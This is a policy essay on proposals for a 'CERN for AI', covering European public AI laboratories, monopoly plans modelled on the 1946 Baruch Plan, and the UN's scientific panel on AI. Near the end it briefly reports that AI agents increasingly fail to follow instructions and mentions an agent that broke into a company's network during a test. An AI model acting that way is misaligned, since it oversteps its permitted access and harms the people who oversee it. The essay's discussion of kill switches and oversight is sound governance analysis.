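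CERN has 25 member states, which together contribute 1,232 million Swiss francs (about $1.5 billion) in 2026. Each country's share reflects its national income. Germany pays the most, at 252 million francs or 20 per cent, and Estonia the least, at two million. Ten associate states, including India and Brazil, add 44 million. Every member sends a government delegate and a scientist to the council but has only one vote, whatever its contribution, and the council normally decides by simple majority.

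Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, credit several other features of CERN. A treaty makes its funding hard to cut, the money is all public, and researchers come from across Europe for a time and then take home what they have learned. Both lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories that wants a similar institution for AI.

This stability comes with slow decisions. In May 2026 the council asked CERN's managers to prepare a decision on a larger accelerator, and it hopes to decide by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026). Particle physicists can wait two years, but if an AI laboratory took that long to order its computers, the hardware would be a generation old when it arrived.

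### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2017, and people have since used the phrase for very different institutions. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued fourteen prominent proposals and three existing projects that carry the label. Some are meant to be a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, and others an international institute for testing models. Still others are meant to make Europe more competitive in computing power or to build frontier models jointly.

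Critics usually distinguish three versions of the idea. The most ambitious would merge the leading companies' work into one project, perhaps with the sole right to build the most advanced systems. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage describes a version he likes, though he is "not totally sure" it is the right plan. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has some sympathy for the idea. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked him whether he would advocate a pause if every other big company agreed to one. He said he thought so, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), and added that he had always hoped researchers would collaborate scientifically as artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) approached.

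A more modest version is a new public developer, usually European, that would train general-purpose models as an alternative to American and Chinese ones. This version has the most political support.

The remaining version is a centre for safety research, which Marcus now favours and Chatham House mainly examines. It would produce things that companies have little commercial reason to supply, such as robustness tests, auditing tools, and datasets for finding harmful biases. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues outlined in 2023 was an early design for such a centre. The centre probably wouldn't own the most capable models, so its staff would depend on companies for access to theirs. Leading companies have promised some access, but Chatham House doubts how much these promises mean without a law behind them.

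The name "CERN for AI" is also used for pooled computing, which need not involve a laboratory. In April 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a "CERN for AI" that would give academics more computing power and data. Critics said it was too narrow, too spread out and had no concrete budget, according to Science Business' *EU science advisers back call for a ‘CERN for AI’* (2024). Switzerland already leads a network called ICAIN that shares computers, data and staff for work on health, farming, climate and humanitarian aid, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The network is useful but has little influence over how anyone builds frontier AI.

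### Two detailed plans

The two fullest plans each describe a new public developer. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) was written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) has 29 authors, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Hoos, and Mark Robinson, who has also proposed an International AI Agency.

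| | Petropoulos and colleagues | Abecassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and European Economic Area states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada; limited membership for others later | "Bridge powers", meaning countries with talent and computers but too little of either to keep up alone |
| Site | A secure central facility plus computing hubs, locations undecided | A few core facilities, locations undecided |
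| Cost | €30–35 billion over three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres | No total |
| Control | A board of national representatives, with votes partly weighted by contribution | Oversight by member states, daily decisions by appointed managers |
| Results | Open release at first, licences for riskier models, access only through the laboratory's own servers for the most dangerous | Founders decide; licences are the working assumption |

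Petropoulos and colleagues take the laboratory's research methods from ARPA, the American defence research agency, rather than CERN. A programme director would spend three months defending a plan before independent experts, then have five to seven years and wide freedom to hire and award grants. The researchers think the laboratory would justify its cost even if only a tenth of its programmes met their goals. At least a quarter of its resources would go to basic research, such as working out what happens inside a model.

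The proposal is to set up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a public-private body under EU law, because a new treaty would take too long. Companies could fund particular programmes in return for part of the intellectual property, but would have no vote on the board. The laboratory would have much less in common with CERN than its name implies, as it would lack the treaty, the equal votes and the purely public funding. Its budget covers three years, while CERN's members commit themselves for at least seven. Swissinfo reports that an EU project could also exclude Switzerland, CERN's host.

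Abecassis and colleagues make a mainly economic case for a shared laboratory. The cost of running a model rises with the number of people who use it, but the cost of training it doesn't, so countries that train one together can split a large fixed expense. They also think a joint project could attract enough talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure somewhat overstates how many might join, since it counts people such as a Canadian or French researcher who has spent twenty years in California and may not want to leave.

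A country could instead use models that other developers release openly, and Abecassis and colleagues concede that some of these trail the best closed models by only about three months in certain abilities. But they argue that this supply may not last, because licences can forbid military use and governments may stop companies from releasing models once they become dangerous enough.

### What Europe has built so far

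In her political guidelines of July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed pooling Europe's AI resources along the lines of CERN. At a summit in Paris the following February, she said she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI" while presenting a plan for very large computing centres called gigafactories. *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (Hogan, 2025) reports that experts welcomed the plan, but some thought it insufficient.

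The Commission's other effort is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which began as a pilot in November 2025. RAISE is a virtual institute meant to help scientists in every field get computing power, data and trained people. The Centre for Future Generations has urged the Commission to give RAISE a central site and its own research teams. Hoos and Irgens describe the wider science programme as mostly a set of calls for research grants.

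Bidding for the gigafactories opened on 30 July 2026. The Commission wants seven, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, which would make each about four times as powerful as the data centres now running in the EU, according to McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. The chips will be American. Together, the seven sites would more than double the computing power of the existing network of 19 centres. The plan counts on €10 billion of public money and €20 billion from private investors. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* explains that the public share includes matching funds from member states. Only about €1 billion of the total is committed so far, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*.

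These machines would be powerful. On the assumptions of the earlier worked example, 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. But companies will build and run the seven sites, which have no common research programme or shared staff, so Hoos and Irgens are right that this is not a CERN.

### How far the money would go

CERN's budget is tiny by AI industry standards. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, it takes in as much in about eight days as CERN's members contribute in a year. The company also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or roughly 600 times CERN's annual contributions.

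Those commitments run over many years, and much of the computing will serve customers, whom a public laboratory might not have to serve. The €30–35 billion plan is therefore a fairer comparison than CERN. It equals about a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme, but only about 4 per cent of Anthropic's commitments.

Abecassis and colleagues estimate what it costs to stay at the frontier. They start with a leading computing cluster that cost $3 billion in 2025 and assume that the price grows 1.9-fold a year:

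$3 billion × 1.9³ ≈ $20.6 billion in 2028

The same method puts the cost of the leading training run at $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025. They acknowledge that the method is unreliable and that other forecasts are far higher. Even on their figures, the €25 billion for data centres would buy one leading cluster in 2028 and about a third of another. The gigafactories look weaker still, because their €30 billion works out at about $4.9 billion per site. That is close to the price of a leading cluster in 2026, but the sites should start operating in mid-2028, according to Stan (2026), in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*, and by then a leading cluster would cost four times as much.

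AI chips also last only about four years, whereas an accelerator can serve physicists for decades. A laboratory with €20 billion worth of chips would have to spend €5 billion a year to replace them, nearly four times what CERN's members now pay in total each year.

Proponents reply that money isn't decisive. They point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which built good models for much less than their American rivals spent, and would rely on new methods instead of matching other developers' scale. This approach may work, but it is a weak basis for promising a place at the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues themselves describe the two companies' results as "below but comparable to" those of frontier models, and McNeil reports that Mistral has not kept pace since.

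Scale is much less of a problem for a safety-research centre. A centre with CERN's budget could buy about 25,000 chips a year by spending half of that budget on them at $30,000 each. That would be plenty for studying models, though not for competing with the companies that make them.

### Secrecy, staff and speed

CERN can publish everything because its discoveries are hard to misuse. Research on AI for cybersecurity can help attackers as well as defenders, so Petropoulos and colleagues would divide the work into security tiers. Universities across Europe could join the less sensitive programmes, while vetted teams at the central site would handle the rest. This is sensible, but the most important results would be shared the least. The plans also abandon CERN's separation from the military. Abecassis and colleagues list stronger armed forces among the benefits for members, which could make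 it harder to recruit researchers who want to work for all of humanity.

Leaks are a related worry. Chatham House notes that researchers who design tests for a company's model may need to copy it, and each copy increases the risk of a leak. Its partial answer is that some safety work, such as studying how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, may not require the latest systems. For the laboratory's own models, Petropoulos and colleagues would appoint a director of security and allow members to expel a country that passed on technology without permission, though expulsion would not recover the weights.

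EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing organisation, has struggled to hire. Petropoulos and colleagues cite this Joint Undertaking as a precedent, but they also quote EU auditors who found that it had added only 21 people, for a total of 36, partly because specialists were so hard to find. They respond that EuroHPC chose to apply restrictive EU staff rules and that a new body could choose otherwise. Britain's AI safety institute has shown that a government can recruit well when it relaxes its own procedures. But the better a laboratory recruits, the more safety researchers it may draw away from companies, a concern that Chatham House and Ho and colleagues both raise.

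Public projects are also slow to buy things. CERN came into being almost five years after the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in 1949. Chatham House expects an AI laboratory to grow faster than a physics project, because its operators can add chips and servers in stages. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that EuroHPC was working ten months after the Commission proposed it. The gigafactories have moved more slowly. Seventeen months passed between von der Leyen's speech in Paris and the opening of bids. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues still expected the first five sites to deliver by 2027, but the target is now mid-2028.

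A public laboratory would also add a competitor to a race that many of the laboratory's supporters consider dangerous. They answer that it would have no shareholders to satisfy and could set an example of careful work, which rivals would have to match to attract the best researchers. But the leading developers would have little reason to copy a laboratory two or three generations behind them, and if it caught up, they would be under more pressure to hurry. A partnership of bridge powers would also leave out the United States and China, where most leading developers are.

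### A laboratory or an inspectorate?

Some AI safety campaigners consider a shared public laboratory a distraction. They think a laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies is politically realistic but would do little for safety. They believe a pause followed by a merger of those companies might help a great deal, but that the companies' leaders would never agree to it. In their view, the main thing missing is enforcement and the political will for it, so governments should first agree on red lines that no developer may cross and then create an inspectorate to check compliance. The Montreal Protocol developed in a similar order, with general commitments first and tighter controls later.

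Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, would instead put joint research on AI's risks ahead of international rules. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit, proposes both an inspection agency and a CERN for AI. The agency would control access to chips and supervise the laboratory, where all frontier training would take place.

The campaigners' argument is strong against a laboratory built to catch up with leading AI developers, which would cost tens of billions of euros and take up a good deal of political attention. It is much weaker against a research centre, which could develop the monitoring devices that an inspectorate would need and that don't exist yet. Petropoulos and colleagues include tamper-resistant hardware of this kind among the programmes their laboratory might run. A much smaller centre could do the same work and publish the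 results, and rival governments would have more reason to trust a device that their own engineers had helped to design.

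## One international laboratory with the sole right to build the most advanced AI

The most ambitious version of a "CERN for AI" would give one international laboratory the sole right to build the most capable systems. Governments would forbid everyone else, including today's leading companies, from training models above a set size. Supporters often cite the United States' 1946 offer to hand its atomic bombs, and the plants that made them, to an international authority.

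### The Baruch Plan

Early that year Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, chaired a committee on the international control of atomic energy. Five consultants, led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, did most of the committee's thinking. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the Los Alamos laboratory.

The consultants' argument, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, began with the limits of inspection. A reactor that generates power also produces plutonium. If countries could run such reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to make sure that none of the plutonium went into weapons, and the consultants thought no inspection system could do that reliably. They wanted to bar countries from doing the dangerous work at all. If only an international agency could mine uranium, anyone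 else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules, whatever the uranium was for, a violation the consultants called a "red light".

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, run the dangerous plants, and do its own research, even on weapons. It argued that an agency that only carried out inspections would soon know too little to recognise new ways of cheating, and would struggle to attract good scientists. It also questioned whether guards could protect a plant from the country around it. In a chapter also available at Atomic Archive, it proposed spreading the plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have theirs, and the government that seized them would need a year or more to make a significant number of bombs.

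Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies, but his main change was to propose that the five permanent members of the Security Council give up their veto over punishment in atomic matters. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, according to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

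The two sides also disagreed about who should disarm first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, and the Authority would start by surveying the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would reveal its resources before the Americans gave up anything important. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have withdrawn after the survey with little loss (*International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Lilienthal's consultants had already pointed out that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down partway (Atomic Archive, section on the transition).

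Five days after Baruch's speech, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months, and pass laws to punish violations within six, according to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Measures to check compliance would come later, and the veto would stay.

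The Soviet position softened a little in November, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But he would not give up the veto over punishment. On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's terms by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The report only made a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The plan had failed by early 1947, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, although token debate continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

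The veto probably mattered less than Baruch thought. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they chose, even by going to war. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had several problems, any of which might have made it fail. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Many American officials wanted to keep the American bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. Whatever the voting rules, any inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

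### MAGIC

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a similar monopoly for AI. They deliberately did not address whether governments would agree to it.

MAGIC would operate from a single, highly secure facility in a politically neutral place such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Its most sensitive computers would have no connection to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for revealing secrets. They would also have to promise not to work on similar projects after leaving, which would probably put off many of the researchers MAGIC most needed.

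Outside the laboratory, member states would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and order cloud companies to block them. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) adds a middle tier, in which companies could train fairly large models under supervision if they first produced evidence that the models would be safe.

The limit was about the size of ChatGPT when Miotti wrote, but it is now very low. A developer could reach it in 90 days with about 320 of the chips in the earlier worked example, which would cost around $10 million. One of the EU's planned gigafactories could reach it in seven hours.

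Members would enforce the ban by registering advanced chips and controlling exports of the chips, their designs and the machines that make them. States that stayed out or cheated would lose access to all three.

The laboratory's researchers would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to rebuild them in a form that people could understand and prove safe. They would move on to more capable systems only if they succeeded. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet that such designs exist. They also warn that a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model could, if it leaked, make the largest models elsewhere much more powerful.

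All member states would share the benefits. The first would come from specialised scientific tools, since a discovery such as a new treatment costs almost nothing to pass on. Income from general-purpose systems might follow, but the proposal does not specify how members would divide it. Any country could join the ban, but only a small, vetted group would see the most advanced research.

Miotti would also give MAGIC an emergency system that could halt a training run or withdraw a model already in use. Officials would practise with it regularly and time how long a shutdown took.

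### Forethought's international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a more detailed plan, with a draft treaty. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The paper's author expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but wants governments to have a plan ready in case a sudden event changes the politics.

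The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is important to the supply chain too, but it would not be a founder because that might keep China from joining later. Members would ban training runs above 10^27 operations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, unless the project ran or approved them.

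The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Unlike MAGIC, which would slow AI down immediately, the project would speed it up at first to build a lead that would let it pause later. The author would gladly accept earlier AGI for more control over how it arrives.

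Votes would follow ownership:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population | 10% |
| On sale in stages to other countries and to companies, which would have no vote | 23% |

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. For major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it follows, it would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders, so it would have to persuade at least five others. But the draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds of the votes. Without the founders' approval as a condition, the United States could make major decisions alone too if companies bought all of the last 23 per cent of the shares and the count excluded those shares because they carry no vote. It would then have 52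 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent.

Under the draft treaty, the United States could also block any major decision, including enforcement, because the other members could never reach a two-thirds majority without it. It would have the kind of veto over punishment that Baruch wanted five countries to give up.

Several physical safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once the project has AGI. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, and unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to act together.

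If non-member countries avoided large training runs and did not attack members, they would get a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

The model for such a laboratory is Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that it is a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. Intelsat also shows that a small group of countries can reach agreement quickly and leave the permanent arrangements for later. But no member could have used its satellites to overpower the others, so its founders had much less to fear from a dominant partner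 than the founders of an AGI laboratory would.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) favors this project over one led by the United Nations because it seems more feasible, would require fewer concessions to authoritarian governments, and could not get stuck in the Security Council. But a UN project would have more legitimacy and would be more likely to include China. The series leaves open whether any international project would be better than well-regulated private companies, since such a project would be a very unusual form of government, might make slow or poor decisions, and would put a great deal of power in one place. Forethought does not plan to continue this line of research.

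### The case for a monopoly

Both proposals depend on roughly the same argument:

1. Competition pushes developers to build advanced AI less safely than they otherwise would.
2. If governments allowed only one developer, that pressure would disappear.
3. Governments could keep the one developer under control.

Good evidence supports the claim about competition. Miotti points out that the voluntary safety policies companies were adopting in 2023 let a company break its own rules if it thought a competitor was creating too much risk.

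Miotti also says that nobody knows how to control AGI. A laboratory without rivals would still face this problem, though it would have more time to solve it. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a single laboratory. They suggest that MAGIC could become a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though this would be somewhat less secure.

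The danger of racing is also a reason to stop everyone, including an official laboratory, from building more advanced AI, as the 2025 draft treaty against building superintelligence would do. Supporters of a monopoly can reply, as Lilienthal's consultants did, that an agency that does no advanced work will not understand what it is supposed to prevent. A shared laboratory also gives countries something in return for giving up their own projects. Both are good reasons to have a laboratory, but not necessarily one that keeps building more powerful systems.

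### Would the race end?

A monopoly has one clear advantage over an inspection agency. If every large training run outside the laboratory is illegal, inspectors don't need to tell civil projects from military ones.

Inspectors would still have to find illegal training runs. In 1946 the consultants could rely on rich uranium deposits being rare and a new mine being suspicious in itself. Advanced chips are already in data centres around the world, doing mostly legal work, so a large building full of them is not a warning sign. Inspectors would still need the tamper-resistant meters that nobody has built yet.

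Better algorithms make the problem worse by reducing the computation a system needs. At the rate assumed in the earlier example, a system that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower MAGIC's limit as algorithms improved. But at the same rate, the limit after five years would be so low that two of today's chips could exceed it in 90 days. Governments could not enforce that limit without watching many private individuals. The monopoly would therefore be temporary, and its value would depend on what the laboratory did with the time. According to Forethought's paper, even a few months' pause at the right moment could be extremely valuable, which seems right if the most dangerous period is short.

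China is the more immediate difficulty. A project led by the United States could end the race among American companies but leave one between the American and Chinese governments. It might make that race more dangerous, because Chinese leaders would see their main rivals combining to build a system that could overpower China. Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict, and proposes letting it join later and offering it profits and security guarantees if it does not. But China would have little reason to trust a promise to respect its sovereignty if the members could safely break it once they had superintelligence. China might also doubt that it would stay in good standing, since the founders would decide that.

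MAGIC deals with this better in theory, because the United States and China could found it together, but they would have to trust each other far more than they do now. In 1946, countries that had just won a war as allies still could not agree.

If a non-member defied the ban, members could cut off its chip supply and trade, though that would put less pressure on China than on most countries. Anything stronger would mean cyberattacks or bombing data centres, and neither proposal explains when members would be willing to do either.

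### Who would control the laboratory?

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that the organisation that builds AGI first could become a world government in practice, depending on how fast AI improved and how little the project needed outsiders. It considers this less likely for a private company than for a project run by one government or a group of them. This risk is a serious problem for the idea that a monopoly is safer, because a monopoly would remove the competitors and regulators that now limit any one developer's power.

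Supporters reply that countries that fear one another will insist on checks, and that a group of democracies is less likely than a single country to become a dictatorship. The first point is persuasive if the members negotiate as near equals, but in Forethought's plan one country has most of the votes and half the computers.

The proposal would therefore depend heavily on its physical safeguards, which are its least certain part. Remote off-switches are still unproven against an owner who can physically reach the chips, and the US government could reach half of them. Splitting the weights protects a model in storage, but a data centre normally has to combine them to run it. A government that seized the building while the model was running might get a working copy.

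MAGIC's single site is also a weakness, because whoever seized it would have the only advanced AI in the world and could start using it straight away. With atomic plants spread among many countries, anyone who seized one would have gained little advantage, and the other countries would have had a year or more to react. A small host country would be less tempted than a great power to seize MAGIC's site for itself, but it would also be less able to defend the site if a great power attacked.

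A central laboratory would also be the world's most valuable target for spies. Its supporters answer that one site is easier to protect than several companies' networks. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which kept its purpose secret although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Soviet spies did obtain the project's secrets, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe this espionage as one cause of the growing mistrust between the American and Soviet governments. A stolen copy of an AI model's weights would also be a finished product, whereas the designs a spy could pass on in 1945 still needed years of industrial work.

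Smaller countries would have little say in Forethought's project. If every country qualified for the reserved shares, India would receive about 0.9 per cent of the total, even though it has more than a sixth of the world's population. A seat on the board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, so India would have to buy a larger stake to get one. The author admits that this arrangement is unjust to most of the world but thinks a fairer one is unlikely. MAGIC would be more open, but it would still have to keep most countries out of the most important research.

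### Why would the leaders give up their lead?

The US government owned the atomic plants it offered to hand over in 1946, but companies own today's leading AI systems. A government would therefore have to buy the companies out or force them to stop. Forethought's project would pay the companies it hired and let others buy shares. Companies it did not hire would still lose the right to build their most valuable products, and would fight the plan in court and in Congress. MAGIC offers companies almost nothing. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the United States and a few other countries to impose bans at home first, then turn them into a treaty.

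Miotti cites polling in Britain and the United States in which 78 per cent supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI. The polling suggests some public backing for international control, but a watchdog is much less drastic than closing every private frontier developer.

The US government would need strong reasons too. Forethought says the United States would get help with costs, talented foreign staff, and more secure supplies of chips, while keeping control of most decisions. The help with costs would be modest. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, far above the estimates of Abecassis and colleagues. At that cost, the United States would pay $520 billion and the other eight founders $150 billion between them.

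The other founders could also pressure Washington by withholding chips or the machines that make them, or by closing their markets to American AI. The author concedes that such threats look unlikely now but thinks they would become plausible if governments believed superintelligence was close. American leaders, however, might be less willing to share a decisive advantage the closer they thought they were to having it.

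Some campaigners would start without the leading powers. Guerreschi, in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, calls for a "Baruch Plan for AI", in which as few as seven countries would begin work on a treaty and a shared laboratory. The United States and China could join only if they did so together. He estimates the cost at $15 billion or more, which is less than Abecassis and colleagues expect a single leading cluster to cost in 2028. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, draws a more cautious lesson from the original Baruch Plan of 1946. It argues that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be good for humanity, so an AI treaty should make it easier for them to do so.

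Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. The history of nuclear control supports this, since governments rejected the Atomic Development Authority and accepted the much weaker IAEA eleven years later. A crisis could still make a monopoly politically possible, as Hiroshima did, but perhaps only briefly. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946, less than a year after the bombing, the US government had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating only for propaganda.

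## The United Nations scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The United Nations has already created two AI bodies, both far more modest than an international laboratory. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports on the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and campaigners together once a year to discuss it. Neither can inspect data centres or give developers orders, but every UN member agreed to the plan behind them.

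### From an advisory group to a resolution

António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. According to Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026), the body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, shifted attention from ethical principles to the design of institutions. Their organisation had suggested an international panel to the advisory body. In September 2024 all 193 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation in which they promised to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue. They then spent eleven months negotiating the details.

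The hardest question was how close governments should be to the scientists. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel that governments might use to influence the panel. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance and were wary of the UN's own agencies, several of which have overlapping AI mandates and compete for shrinking donations.

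Governments could not agree on detailed operating rules, so they settled for a vague four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to its records.

### What the resolution permits

The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals and do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 names, and the General Assembly appoints them. He must balance expertise, geography and gender, and consider governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

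The Inquirer reported that more than 2,600 people applied or were put forward, and that three UN bodies reviewed them before Guterres chose the members. The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists members from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each. The United States and China, which have about 90 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance, therefore hold a tenth of the seats. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

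The panel summarises and analyses existing research. It must give the UN one report a year and can issue shorter briefs when it thinks they are needed. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can warn governments that safeguards are failing but cannot tell them which law to pass. The panel and the Global Dialogue must both leave out military AI, so the panel could study an agent that broke into a company's network during a commercial test, but not an army's version of the same agent.

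The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside another UN event. The panel presents its report, ministers speak, and participants discuss a few themes. Two co-chairs then write a non-binding summary. The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate, because its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about which issues should take priority.

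Neither body has a dedicated budget. The UN Secretariat supports them from its existing resources, and the resolution invites states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose publicly. During its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, the General Assembly can decide whether to continue or change the two bodies.

### The climate panel as a comparison

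People often call the new panel "an IPCC for AI", but it works quite differently from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Large teams of scientists | The 40 members, who may consult outside experts |
| Role of governments | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve the summary for policymakers | Appoint the members, but do not approve reports |
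| Speed | Six to seven years for each assessment | A report every year, with briefs in between |
| Rules of procedure | A plenary of all member states decides them | The resolution does not say how to decide them |

Government approval gives an IPCC summary much of its political weight, since a government that has accepted the wording cannot easily dismiss it later. It also gives every government a chance to delay or weaken the text, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The AI panel avoids this problem. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published a report less than four months later.

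The drawback is that no government has committed itself to the panel's findings. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN or any government, and that members need not endorse every point. Oweke adds that the panel's short briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

A government that dislikes the panel's conclusions can ignore them more easily than a text its own diplomats had approved. For AI, speed is probably worth this drawback. A seven-year assessment begun when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would finish in late 2029.

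### The first report and the Geneva meeting

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The panel also described an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence to make good rules, but they may miss their chance to act if they wait until it is conclusive. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and it found growing evidence that some already do not.

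Specialists would have known most of this, because the panel summarises existing research. The report is more useful to the many governments that have no AI experts of their own and would otherwise have to rely on what companies tell them.

The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia were co-chairs, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The CADE Project's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never before joined a discussion on AI governance. At the meeting, he announced several initiatives of his own, including a pledge on child safety and a global fund to help countries build AI capacity.

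Governments did not negotiate any commitments in Geneva, but the co-chairs' summary records converging views on issues such as narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries and protecting children. Two people who led the safety discussions, Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, thought the UN could do more immediately. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay 2026), they complained that the scientists and the diplomats work on separate tracks. The resolution's wording supports the complaint. It lets the panel present its report at the Dialogue, but its list of what the co-chairs should take into account in the 2027 consultations mentions earlier summaries and contributions from other stakeholders and does not name the panel.

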